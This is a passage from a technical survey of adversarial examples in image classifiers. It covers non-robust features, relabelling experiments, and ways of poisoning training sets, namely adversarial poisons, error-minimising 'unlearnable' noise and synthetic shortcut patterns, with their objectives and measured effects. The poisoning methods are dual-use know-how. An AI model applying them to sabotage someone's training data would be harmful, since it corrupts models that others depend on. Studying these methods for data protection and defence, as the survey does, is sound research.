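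Goh's 23.5% should be compared with the 63.3% accuracy in the random-target experiment. Goh describes it as "out of 88%", but 88% is the accuracy on Restricted ImageNet, and the test used CIFAR-10. On that comparison, robust features can reproduce about 37% of the random-target accuracy, or a quarter if we count only accuracy above chance. This is a lower bound, since a nonlinear model might extract more. Ilyas and colleagues found a similar number in their own control, where a new network trained on random-target perturbations from the adversarially trained network correctly classified 25.2% of clean images. The 63.3% therefore reflects both robust and non-robust features. Goh acknowledged that the test does not undermine the 43.7% result, which is the better evidence that non-robust features exist.

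The fixed-target result also helps address a weakness in the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. Goh pointed out that a feature can meet the definition if it is the sum of a useful robust feature and a fragile quantity unrelated to the class. The sum predicts the label on clean data because of the robust part, and an attacker can reverse it through the fragile part, even though the fragile part carries no information about the class. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the point but replied that such features could not have produced their results, because an attack would change only the fragile part. The robust part would then be paired with the wrong label, and a network trained on the fixed-target dataset would fail on clean images.

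### Perturbations that teach nothing about clean images

The most serious challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran accepted that PGD finds features, but thought this might be a side effect of how PGD works. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a dog so that a network classifies it as an airplane. Airplanes usually appear against blue sky, so following the gradient towards "airplane" probably makes the picture a little bluer as well as exploiting accidents of that particular network. Nakkiran wanted to create perturbations that exploited only those accidents.

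To get them, Nakkiran trained ten more networks f₁, …, f₁₀ that differed from the attacked network f in their random starting weights, and looked for a perturbation within the budget that minimises

L(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y)

The first term is low when the attacked network outputs the target class t, and the second is low when the other ten networks still output the true class y. Any pattern that all the networks classify as "airplane" would increase the second term, so the search has to avoid it.

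With a budget of 8/255 per colour value, the method fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for PGD. On a newly trained network not used in the search, it produced the target class 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of perturbation, and also with a Euclidean budget of 2.5.

| Perturbations in the fixed-target training set | Clean images given their true label | Clean images given the shifted label |
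|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, PGD, length 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, PGD on an adversarially trained network, length 0.5 | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, PGD, 8/255 per value | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring, 8/255 per value | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Nakkiran, PGD, length 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring, length 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The networks trained on non-transferring perturbations learned to match the visible animals with the wrong labels they were given in training. Their accuracy on true labels is therefore below the 10% expected from guessing, because a network that had learned the shifted labels perfectly would score zero.

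These perturbations may still carry some information, however. The second term of the search pushes each image towards what the other ten networks recognise as its true class, so the perturbed dog image may contain slightly more evidence of a dog than the original. The new training set pairs this extra evidence with the wrong label, which would itself lower accuracy on clean images. Random targets would have been a useful check, because visible features could not then have masked a faint signal of the target class. The experiment does show that a perturbation can fool one network almost every time without teaching another network to recognise the target class.

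In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues said they had never claimed that adversarial examples could not be bugs. They distinguished two possible worlds. In the first, a network is sensitive to some direction in the input that has no bearing on real images, perhaps because it has overfitted its training data. Better training would remove the problem, and a network trained on the resulting adversarial examples would learn to rely on a meaningless direction and fail on clean images. In the second, the direction helps the network classify real images, and the network is vulnerable because it relies on it. The relabelling experiment could succeed only if the second world was at least partly true. Nakkiran concluded that both kinds of direction exist, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. He gave a further example of the first world, covered in a later section, in which a few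 wrong labels made a network fragile on plain black and white images.

Engstrom and colleagues also added the non-transferring perturbations to their comparison of architectures as another data point. That point had almost no transfer and almost no learning, and it fell on the same trend line as the others.

Nakkiran's table seems to weaken one part of the reply. Engstrom and colleagues argued that if PGD added only a small leak of non-robust features, networks trained on the fixed-target dataset would still mostly follow the visible animals, whereas theirs followed the perturbations. Nakkiran's network also followed the perturbations, though narrowly, when the PGD perturbations had length 2.5. Under the budget of 8/255, it followed the visible animals more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%. The non-robust features still lifted accuracy well above chance, even though the visible features directly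 opposed them, but which kind of feature a network follows more often seems to depend on the network, the attack and the details of training.

Another commentator, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was simply copying the old one, which is called distillation. He showed that a network can also learn from other mislabelled data, such as a moderately accurate model's mistakes on ordinary photographs. The reply was that the new network cannot be copying weights, since the results hold across architectures. It may be copying features, but then those features must be useful ones. For example, a model that calls a horse on grass a frog may do so because it associates green backgrounds with frogs. A second model can learn this association from the mistake, and the association does help to identify frogs. The reply is convincing, because what a network learns from perturbations can help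 it on clean photographs only if those photographs contain the same patterns.

### Why a mislabelled training set can teach the right answer

The averaging rule from the previous section shows how this can happen. Applied directly to the colour values, it sets the weights to w = (1/N) Σ yₙxₙ. The strongest perturbation of length ε towards a new label tₙ is then ε tₙ w/‖w‖. Train a second classifier by the same rule on the perturbed images with their new labels, and because tₙ² = 1 its weights are

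w′ = (1/N) Σ tₙxₙ + ε w/‖w‖

The first term comes from the visible images, and the second is the old classifier, rebuilt from the perturbations. With random labels, the first term shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, and the new classifier points the same way as the old one. With swapped labels, the first term is exactly −w, so the second term outweighs it only if ε is larger than ‖w‖.

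In the earlier example, where photographs differ from the midpoint by 0.02 in every value, ‖w‖ is about 1.1. With a budget of 0.5, random labels give w′ ≈ 0.45w, which classifies correctly, and swapped labels give w′ ≈ −0.55w, which classifies incorrectly. Real networks passed the fixed-target test at this budget, which suggests that they give faint patterns more weight than simple averaging does, as the toy model did when it multiplied b by ten.

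Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a result of this form for networks with one hidden layer. Each perturbation is a weighted sum of the training images, and the new network's decision boundary has the same two parts. With random labels, the perturbations determine the new network's prediction for most test inputs, except those that closely resemble a few training images. The proof assumes that the training images are nearly at right angles to one another and that the limit on perturbation size shrinks as the training set grows.

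*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removes both requirements, allowing any data and any perturbation budget, but it assumes a very wide network. It gives conditions under which the new network's answer matches that of a network trained on clean data, chiefly that the input lies far enough from the decision boundary. Both papers' proofs concern shallow networks with two classes, and they explain only patterns in the raw pixels, not the more abstract features that deep networks also compute.

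The earlier paper also repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a different network. Perturbations limited in Euclidean length gave 77.1% accuracy with random targets and 42.8% with fixed ones, and perturbations limited per colour value gave 77.2% and 51.5%. When Kumano and colleagues added the perturbations to pure noise instead of photographs, accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. On handwritten digits, perturbed noise still gave 28–33%. They suggest that noise differs too much from photographs for a network to apply what it learns from one to the other.

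### Features for one kind of training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides supervised classification, in which a network learns from labels. They used another of Ilyas and colleagues' methods for constructing a dataset, which alters a randomly chosen image until a network's last-layer activations match those for a second image, then gives the altered image the second image's label. With an ordinary network, the altered image still looks mostly like the starting image, and the dataset contains mainly non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues found that a classifier trained on this dataset reached 87.7% accuracy on clean images but almost none under attack.

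Li and colleagues trained networks on such datasets using three methods that learn without labels: contrastive learning (matching altered copies of the same image), masked image modelling (filling in hidden patches) and diffusion (removing noise). They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across all the methods was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. Adversarial examples transferred poorly between methods, even with the same architecture, but transferred well between architectures trained with labels.

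Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, and compare them to a backdoor trigger. The comparison goes too far in one respect, because a trigger predicts the label only in poisoned data, whereas these features predict it in clean photographs. Training without labels may do little to make a network learn a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting them. But the result narrows the original claim, because much of the information, though real, is useful mainly to networks trained to classify.

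### Which perturbations are features?

Recent work suggests that some, but not all, adversarial perturbations carry real information about classes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats the relabelling experiments and supports their conclusion that networks can learn non-robust features even when robust features indicate a different class. It uses the term "adversarial bugs" only for adversarial examples that do not rely on features of the data. Superposition, which Gorton and Lewis propose as a cause of vulnerability, could produce either kind of perturbation, depending on whether separately trained networks arrange their features similarly.

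*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) extends the experiment to changes that alter a classifier's answer while keeping the image realistic. Networks trained on these images with the target labels classified the original images about as well as networks trained on adversarial perturbations did, and relied less on misleading correlations. This suggests that learning from altered images is a general phenomenon, but it is weaker evidence for hidden features, since realistic changes may include visible features.

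The best test of a perturbation is to train a new network on images labelled with the perturbation's target class, rather than the class they visibly show, and see whether it can classify clean images. Ordinary PGD perturbations made on ordinary networks pass this test, so they contain features useful for classification, though probably mixed with quirks of the network that produced them. Nakkiran's perturbations fail it and are mostly quirks. Transfer is easier to check and is also a useful guide, because a perturbation that fools many separately trained networks probably acts on something they all learned from the data. Nakkiran also noticed that restoring the original labels in the relabelling experiment gives a method for poisoning a training set.

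## What happens when a network is trained on adversarial examples?

The outcome depends on the labels. Ilyas and colleagues labelled perturbed photographs with their target classes, and a new network learned to recognise the real classes. If the same photographs keep their correct labels, a new network learns to confuse the classes. Nakkiran pointed this out in 2019. His argument needs no new experiment and starts from the fixed-target dataset, where each image's target is the next class in the list.

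1. Perturb every dog towards "frog" and label it "frog". Treat the other classes in the same way.
2. Train a network on these images. It gives 43.7% of clean images their true label, so it often classifies a clean frog as "frog".
3. Return to the training set and replace every label with the one before it in the list, so that "frog" becomes "dog" and "horse" becomes "frog". Leave the images alone.
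4. The perturbed dogs now have the label "dog", which is correct, and so are all the other labels.
5. Train again. A network treats its ten labels as ten numbered outputs, so renaming them changes only the names of its answers. Where the first network answered "frog", the second answers "dog".

The second network therefore classifies 43.7% of clean images as the class before the right one, for example labelling cats as birds and dogs as deer. Its accuracy is 16.2%, because the first network gave that share of clean images the label of the next class, and the renaming makes those labels correct. Adding perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5 to correctly labelled training images thus cut accuracy from 95.3% to 16.2%.

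The same step turns Nakkiran's experiments into poisoning results. With a budget of 8/255, his ordinary PGD perturbations would leave an accuracy of 40.4%, and his non-transferring ones would leave 75.9%. Both kinds almost always fooled the network they were made for, but the non-transferring ones are a weak poison for another network because they exploit only the quirks of the first.

### An ordinary attack in place of the two-level problem

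Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, turned this effect into a practical attack. Instead of tackling the two-level problem, they left the victim out of the calculation. They trained a crafting model on clean data, froze its weights θ\*, and ran PGD on every training image:

maximise Σᵢ L(θ\*, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) with every ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

Each image keeps its correct label yᵢ. A second version pushes each class towards another one:

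minimise Σᵢ L(θ\*, xᵢ + δᵢ, g(yᵢ)) with every ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here g is a permutation that assigns every class to a different one. Fowl and colleagues shifted each class three places along the list of classes, so images of cats were perturbed towards "frog" and images of frogs towards "truck". Neither formula includes the victim's weights or its accuracy on clean images, so the attack depends entirely on the perturbations transferring to the victim.

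The poisoner in this set-up can alter all the training data but does not know the victim's architecture, starting weights or training routine. Fowl and colleagues had in mind a social media company that wants to publish its users' photographs while making them useless to anyone who scrapes them to train a model. Because the crafting model is fixed, the company can perturb each photograph as it arrives. For CIFAR-10, training the crafting model and computing the poisons took about six hours on four graphics processors.

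The table gives the accuracy on clean test images of a ResNet-18 after training on each dataset.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.56% | 66.56% |
| Random noise, 8/255 | 90.52% | not reported |
| Untargeted attack, 4/255 | 40.14% | 45.07% |
| Untargeted attack, 8/255 | 6.25% | 36.63% |
| Permuted classes, 4/255 | 23.79% | 3.57% |
| Permuted classes, 8/255 | 7.25% | 1.45% |

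A victim with 6.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 does worse than random guessing, which would score 10%, so it has learned something systematically wrong. The best earlier method in the comparison reduced accuracy to 19.85%. Four other architectures trained on the same untargeted poisons had accuracies between 6% and 11%, and the ResNet-18 had between 10% and 19% when trained on poisons computed on four other crafting models.

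On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the permutation makes a much larger difference. Fowl and colleagues suspect that an untargeted attack pushes the images into relatively few classes. If images with many different labels receive the same "ostrich" pattern, the pattern is a poor predictor of the label and the victim network can ignore it. The untargeted attack is also less reliable, because its success depends on its random starting perturbation. Its published figures come from one of the more effective poisoned datasets. The permuted attack is therefore a fairer measure of the method, and on CIFAR-10 it is nearly as strong as the untargeted one.

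Not every adversarial example makes a good poison. Fowl and colleagues used 250 steps of PGD, where Mądry and colleagues had used seven. The victim's accuracy was 9.87% with 100 steps, 16.53% with 50, and 76.35% with the one-step fast gradient sign method. This helps to explain the apparently contradictory earlier finding, noted by Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, that 20-step PGD examples failed as poisons. A poison probably needs a stronger perturbation than a test-time attack because it has to give the victim a pattern that it will learn in preference to the visible object, whereas a test-time attack only has to move an image across a decision boundary.

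### What the victim learns

Fowl and colleagues considered two explanations for why a network trained on the poisoned images does badly on clean ones. The poisoned images might be so unlike natural ones that nothing the network learns from them carries over. Or they might contain useful features of other classes, which the network learns under the wrong labels. Random noise of the same size does little harm, which is evidence against the first explanation, and several further tests support the second.

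The victim network classified 99.99% of its poisoned training images correctly, but only 6.16% of the clean versions of those images. Most of the clean images therefore act as adversarial examples for the poisoned network, which misclassifies them even though each is within the perturbation budget of an image it classifies correctly.

The victim's errors also follow the permutation. If the poisoner perturbs images of cats towards "frog", the victim is trained on images that have faint frog features but are labelled "cat", and it later classifies clean frogs as cats. Fowl and colleagues compared the crafting model's predictions on perturbed images with the victim's predictions on clean test images and found that the two networks confused the same pairs of classes.

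The next experiment used the same poisoned images but replaced their correct labels with the crafting model's predictions. Accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69% when the new labels were the crafting model's full class probabilities, and to 78.98% when they were only its top class. A victim could not use this as a defence, because relabelling the images requires the crafting model, which takes clean data to train.

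The labels a trained network gives to any set of images could carry information about its decision boundaries. Wallace had raised a similar objection to the original relabelling experiment. To test this, Fowl and colleagues had the CIFAR-10 crafting model label photographs of house numbers, then trained a new network on those images and labels. It reached 30.19% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, which is well above guessing, so the labels pass on some information. But the same kind of label gave 78.98% with poisoned CIFAR-10 images. The control could understate how much the labels contribute, because photographs of house numbers may be poorly suited to passing on information about animals and vehicles.

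Poisons crafted with an adversarially trained model left the victim with 81.79% accuracy. This agrees with the renaming argument, under which the similar control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues counts as a poison that leaves 65.5% accuracy.

In another experiment, Fowl and colleagues removed every image of a cat from the relabelled, permuted dataset. A network trained on the rest could still recognise clean cats, although the only training images labelled "cat" were perturbed airplanes. It failed on clean frogs because the missing cat images were the ones labelled "frog". It tended to classify clean frogs as trucks, the label that images of frogs had in its training set. The network had evidently learned the visible features as well as the hidden ones, and it used the visible features when no training label matched the hidden ones.

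Later work supports the idea that the victim network keeps learning, but learns the wrong things. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) tracked how strongly small changes to a network's weights affect its training loss, and counted the weights that still mattered as training went on. On CIFAR-10, the average count was 164% of its clean-training value with the poisons of Fowl and colleagues, compared with 16% to 46% for five other kinds of poison. The contrast was weaker on larger photographs, where most of the other poisons also scored above 100%.

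If a poisoned network has learned real features but associates them with the wrong labels, someone with clean data should be able to repair it by changing only how it uses those features. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) reports that reweighting the features of poisoned networks gave high test accuracy for some poisons, and that adversarial poisons were among those with the best recovery. Poisoning may therefore fail to protect a company's users, since a scraper's model can have low accuracy and still contain usable information about their photographs.

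### Why this is not adversarial training

Adversarial training also uses adversarial examples with correct labels, but it keeps recomputing them, and the network becomes more robust. It solves

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), with the maximum taken over δᵢ within the budget

whereas the victim of a poisoner solves

minimise over θ: Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), with every δᵢ fixed in advance

In a poisoned dataset, a cat image perturbed towards "frog" has the same faint frog features throughout training. Those features always predict the label "cat", so gradient descent learns to use them. In adversarial training, the first perturbation may also add frog features. But once the network starts using them as evidence for "cat", the attack that raises the loss most removes them. No faint feature can then predict the label for long, so the network does better to rely on features that an attack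 within the budget cannot reverse. In the earlier toy example, poisoning reversed the weight on the faint number b, whereas adversarial training shrinks it.

Another difference is that an adversarially trained network has to give the right answer everywhere within the budget around each training image, while the victim has to fit only one point per image. The clean image lies within the budget of its poisoned version, so a victim that trains adversarially on poisoned data also learns to classify clean images. In the tests of Fowl and colleagues, this brought accuracy back to 83.01%.

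### How much of the data must be poisoned?

A small share of clean data undoes most of the damage. Fowl and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images in different proportions and compared training on each mixture with training on its clean part alone.

| Clean share of the training set | Clean part alone | Clean part plus poisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% |
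| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% |

With 5,000 clean images in the mixture, the 45,000 poisoned ones helped slightly. On ImageNet with 10% clean data, adding the poisons raised accuracy from 45.18% to 47.81%. Fowl and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted to make the data useless to a scraper, and the poisoned images add almost nothing to what the scraper already has. The same result is close to failure for a saboteur trying to lower the model's accuracy. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) notes that attacks of this family usually need to poison the entire training set.

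The correct labels help explain why. In a mixed training set, faint frog features appear with the label "cat" on poisoned images and "frog" on clean ones, so they no longer predict the label consistently. The visible animal matches the label on both kinds of image, so the network has to use it to reach a low loss on the whole set.

Liu and colleagues offer a more general account. Let α be the poisoned share of the data, and let L_c and L_p be the average losses on the clean and poisoned parts. A small training step of size η changes the loss on the clean part by about

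−η ∇L_c · [α ∇L_p + (1 − α) ∇L_c]

Suppose the two gradients are at right angles, so their dot product is zero. The change is then −η(1 − α)‖∇L_c‖². With 90% of the data poisoned, the network learns from the clean images at a tenth of the speed, but the poisoned images don't undo that learning. Liu and colleagues support the right-angle assumption with measurements, but it cannot hold for every poison. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) describes one that lowers accuracy when mixed with clean data. Training on a clean half of CIFAR-10 gave 91.16% accuracy, and adding the poisoned images cut this to 69.68%.

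Whether the victim has clean images of the attacked class matters more than the overall share of poisoned images. Fowl and colleagues poisoned the photographs of 50 people in a face-recognition dataset that contained more than 10,000 others, and the accuracy for those 50 fell from 86% to 8%. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoning only the airplanes in CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy on clean airplanes from 95.9% to 0.2%, while the other nine classes stayed at about 95%. Swapped features cannot be the whole explanation here. The victim was also trained on clean images of the other classes and learned them properly, so it must have distinguished poisoned airplanes by something in the perturbation that those classes lack.

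### Replications and limits from 2025 and 2026

Recent replications confirm that Fowl and colleagues' poisons work, but the size of the effect varies. The results below all use a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and the ImageNet subset also has 100 classes.

| Replication | Dataset | Clean training | Poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 94.45% | 11.21% |
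| Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 76.65% | 3.73% |
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, random flips and crops | 91.45% | 19.11% |
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, no flips or crops | 83.93% | 35.90% |
| Ye and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 94.11% | 29.85% |
| Ye and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 75.23% | 33.75% |
| Ye and colleagues | ImageNet subset | 69.13% | 1.20% |

None of them reproduced the fall below chance. The two results on CIFAR-100 differ by 30 percentage points, which suggests that the details of crafting and training matter a good deal. For example, the table shows that random flips and crops, which usually help a network generalise, made the poison stronger. Fowl and colleagues had applied random alterations to the images while crafting, so their perturbations may work better against networks trained with such alterations.

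The effect of the poisons also depends on the victim's architecture. Zhu and colleagues found that poisons crafted on a ResNet-18 cut a vision transformer's accuracy from 90.92% to 24.21%, and that of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, from 80.68% to 31.38%. The accuracy of a plain two-layer network barely changed, at 55.78% compared with 56.15% on clean data. The simplest explanation is that the perturbations act on features that deep networks compute and a two-layer network does not.

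Zhu and colleagues found further support for this when they tested how well a linear classifier, which can use only simple patterns in the raw pixels, could fit various poisoned training sets. It fitted more than 99% of the images for several other poisons, but 56.96% for the adversarial poisons, not far above the 47.99% for clean images.

Zhu and colleagues propose that all these poisons work by reducing the mutual information between a network's features for clean images and its features for their poisoned versions, meaning that one set of features reveals less about the other. Across the poisons they tested, larger reductions tended to go with larger falls in accuracy (rank correlation 0.78). This is a useful summary of the damage, but unlike the account based on swapped features, it does not predict which wrong answer a victim network will give.

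Nearly all of these experiments train the victim from scratch, but many practitioners start from a network already trained on other images. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, found that such pretraining weakens several other poisons that alter the whole training set. With one of these poisons, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached only 10.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while one pretrained on ImageNet reached 82.72%, compared with 84.10% on clean data. A poison they designed for pretrained victims cut accuracy to 14.40%, so pretraining does not protect completely. They did not test the poisons of Fowl and colleagues, and the result is hard to guess. A pretrained network already recognises many visible objects, so it depends less on faint features, but it has probably learned some of the same faint features from its earlier training images.

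## Can hidden noise spoil training data without imitating another class?

The adversarial poisons of Fowl and colleagues raise a crafting model's loss, which gives a photograph of a cat some faint features of a frog. A few months earlier, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, had spoiled training data with noise that does the reverse. Their noise lowers the loss, so each image becomes easier to classify correctly, yet a network trained on such images does badly on clean ones. The two objectives are

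adversarial poison: maximise over δ: Σᵢ L(θ\*, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), with θ\* fixed after clean training

unlearnable example: minimise over θ and δ: Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

with every ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε in both. Because the weights and the noise both work to lower the same loss, Huang and colleagues call theirs a min-min problem. They solve it in alternation.

1. Start with an untrained crafting model.
2. Train it for a few steps on the images with their current noise.
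3. Update the noise on every image with PGD, but move each colour value against the slope of the loss instead of along it.
4. Return to the second step until the model misclassifies only a small share of the noisy images.

The crafting model must get only a little training between updates of the noise. If it were well trained, the noise would probably strengthen real frog features in pictures of frogs, which would help the victim. A model that has learned little about frogs can produce an arbitrary pattern instead.

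On CIFAR-10, the noise cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 94.77% to 19.93%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 60.42% to 12.20%. Huang and colleagues also tried giving all the images of a class the same noise, which cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 16.42%.

Noise can spoil a training set without imitating another class. Even random noise, which does not imitate any class, worked when every image in a class shared it, although the victim model did well for about 15 passes through the data before its accuracy collapsed.

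### Why easy images teach so little

Huang and colleagues explain the effect by saying that the noise leaves the network "nothing" to learn. With cross-entropy loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives that class. An image with p = 0.5 therefore pushes the score up fifty times as hard as one with p = 0.99. Once the network is confident of an image's correct class, that image hardly changes the weights.

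A new victim is not confident about anything, however, so it must first learn to read the noise. A small example shows how this can crowd out the real content. Suppose a classifier can use a visible feature, equal to 1 for frogs and −1 for ships, and a planted feature, equal to 10 for poisoned frogs, −10 for poisoned ships and 0 for clean images. Gradient descent from zero changes each weight in proportion to its feature, so the weights are always (t, 10t) for some t. A poisoned frog scores

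t · 1 + 10t · 10 = 101t

When t reaches about 0.05, this score is 5, which means a probability of 99.3% for "frog", and learning almost stops. A clean frog then scores only 0.05, a probability of 51%. If the same classifier were trained on clean images until its training score was also 5, it would give a clean frog a probability of 99.3%.

The weight on the visible feature keeps its correct sign here but is too small to be useful. With ten classes and varied photographs, other influences on the scores can easily outweigh it. An adversarial poison, by contrast, can reverse the weight on a faint feature.

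The example also suggests why pretraining can protect a model from the noise. If the weight on the visible feature starts at 5, the loss is already low, so the classifier learns little from the noise. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that unlearnable examples are vulnerable to pretraining.

### An earlier search for the worst noise

Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, had earlier tackled the two-level problem without deciding in advance what the noise should look like. They called their work a "training time analogy of adversarial examples". Their noise comes from an autoencoder-like network g with weights ξ, which takes an image and returns a perturbation within the budget. The objective is

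maximise over ξ: Σ L(θ\*(ξ), x, y)
where θ\*(ξ) minimises Σ L(θ, x + g(x), y) over θ

Feng and colleagues train a stand-in for the victim model on the perturbed images and record its weights along the way. They then return to each recorded set of weights, let the model take one more training step on perturbed data, and adjust the noise generator g so that this step does more harm to performance on clean data. They repeat this cycle 500 times, each time with a new stand-in. Working one training step at a time avoids differentiating through the whole run, but the method is still slow. Fowl and colleagues say it takes five to seven days on a graphics processor for simple datasets.

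Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.28% to 28.77% with a noise budget of about 8/255. To find out what the victim model had learned, Feng and colleagues tested it on the noise alone. It predicted the correct label for 72.98% of the noise patterns made for test images, so it was relying heavily on the noise.

On handwritten digits, with a much larger noise limit of 0.3, accuracy fell from 99.32% to 0.25%. A network that ignored the digits would still be right about a tenth of the time, so the victim network must have connected real features of the digits with wrong labels. In another test, Feng and colleagues designed the noise to make the network classify each digit as the next one, and it did so on 79.7% of test images. A search for the most harmful noise can therefore find wrong-class features as well as patterns that the network learns instead of the image content.

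### The shortcut account

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for a property that these kinds of noise share. They subtracted the clean photographs from the poisoned ones, gave each perturbation the label of its photograph, and trained a linear classifier on the result. It fitted 100% of the perturbations from the autoencoder method, from error-minimising noise and from adversarial examples aimed at a chosen class. The figure was 91.5% for untargeted adversarial examples and only 49.9% for clean photographs.

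They concluded that the noise works as a shortcut, an easily learned pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not on ordinary inputs. If so, the optimisation should be unnecessary. They tested this by making patterns without a crafting model. For each class they chose a random centre, drew a short list of numbers around it for every image, enlarged each number into a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, and weakened the resulting pattern until it was hard to see.

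These patterns cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.69% to 13.54%, compared with 19.93% for error-minimising noise and 6.25% for adversarial poisons. Generating them took under three seconds, while the other two methods took about an hour. But without the patches, random flips and crops during training kept the victim's accuracy high.

This is good evidence that a simple pattern is enough. It is weaker evidence about how the other poisons work, because a victim trains on the noise and the photograph together. Noise that is easy to classify on its own may be much harder to pick out in a photograph.

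### Noise that a linear classifier cannot sort

In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues looked for a counterexample by repeating the linear test on autoregressive noise, in which a fixed rule for each class computes every pixel from its neighbours. A linear classifier fitted 39.58% of these perturbations, compared with 53.88% of clean photographs. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on images with this noise classified only 13.77% of clean images correctly.

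Poison noise therefore doesn't have to be linearly separable to work. The shortcut explanation still holds if shortcuts include other patterns that a network learns easily. A two-layer convolutional network can sort autoregressive noise by class because it slides small filters over the image, which easily detect rules relating neighbouring pixels. Which patterns are easy to learn depends on the victim model's architecture.

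They then removed from each poisoned image the features a linear classifier had used to predict the label, and trained a new network on what remained. If a linear shortcut had caused the drop in accuracy, removing it should restore accuracy. Accuracy rose from 25.75% to 87.99% for the synthetic patterns of Yu and colleagues, but only from 7.96% to 14.74% for adversarial poisons, and it did not improve for autoregressive noise. The linear shortcut explains the harm from the synthetic patterns well, but the perfect linear fit to targeted adversarial noise does little to explain why that noise is harmful.

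Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also questioned whether a victim learns only the shortcut. They saved a ResNet-18 after each pass through the poisoned data, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images. The table gives the best accuracy that any saved version then reached on clean test images.

| Data used to train the frozen layers | Accuracy after retraining the last layer |
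|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 35.97% |
| Error-minimising noise, different for each image | 39.56% |
| Error-minimising noise, same for each class | 34.09% |
| Synthetic patterns of Yu and colleagues | 43.31% |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.73% |
| Random noise, same for each class | 66.79% |
| Adversarial poisons | 69.99% |

With adversarial poisons, the features kept improving throughout training. With autoregressive and random noise, useful features appeared in the first few passes, then deteriorated as the network began to rely on the noise. Error-minimising noise left almost no useful features, so the "nothing to learn" account fits it best.

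The comparison slightly overstates how well the poisoned networks perform, because it uses the saved version with the highest test accuracy. It also does not give a scraper a practical way around the poison, because Fowl and colleagues reached a higher accuracy by training from scratch on 5,000 clean images alone.

### How to tell the two mechanisms apart

| Test | Features of another class | Shortcut |
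|---|---|---|
| Errors on clean images | Follow the classes that the attacker paired, and accuracy can fall below chance | Follow no chosen pairing, and accuracy falls towards chance |
| Relabelling with the crafting model's answers | Teaches the real classes | Changes almost nothing |
| Adding clean images | Removes most of the damage | Removes most of the damage |

The victim model's errors are the most useful clue to whether a poison imitates another class. Of the eleven poisons that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10, only the adversarial one pushed the victim's accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing. Victims of adversarial poisons also confuse the classes that the attacker paired. By contrast, when Huang and colleagues added error-minimising noise only to the bird images, the victim misclassified most clean birds but did not mistake other animals for birds. It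 had apparently learned to recognise birds by the noise, which clean images lack.

Relabelling poisoned data with the crafting model's predictions distinguishes the two mechanisms. With adversarial poisons, those predictions differ from the original labels, which is why training on them restored most of the accuracy for Fowl and colleagues. Error-minimising noise makes the crafting model predict the original labels, so relabelling corrects nothing, and a model can still predict the labels from the noise.

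Mixing in clean data does not distinguish the two. Yu and colleagues measured 82.6% accuracy when training on only the clean 10% of the images. Adding the other 90% raised it to 85.2% with error-minimising noise, 85.3% with adversarial poisons and 85.7% with synthetic patterns. In the small example above, a clean frog has a planted feature of 0, so the classifier can lower its loss only by learning the visible feature. Conflicting labels on faint features have the same effect.

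### Protecting faces and artwork

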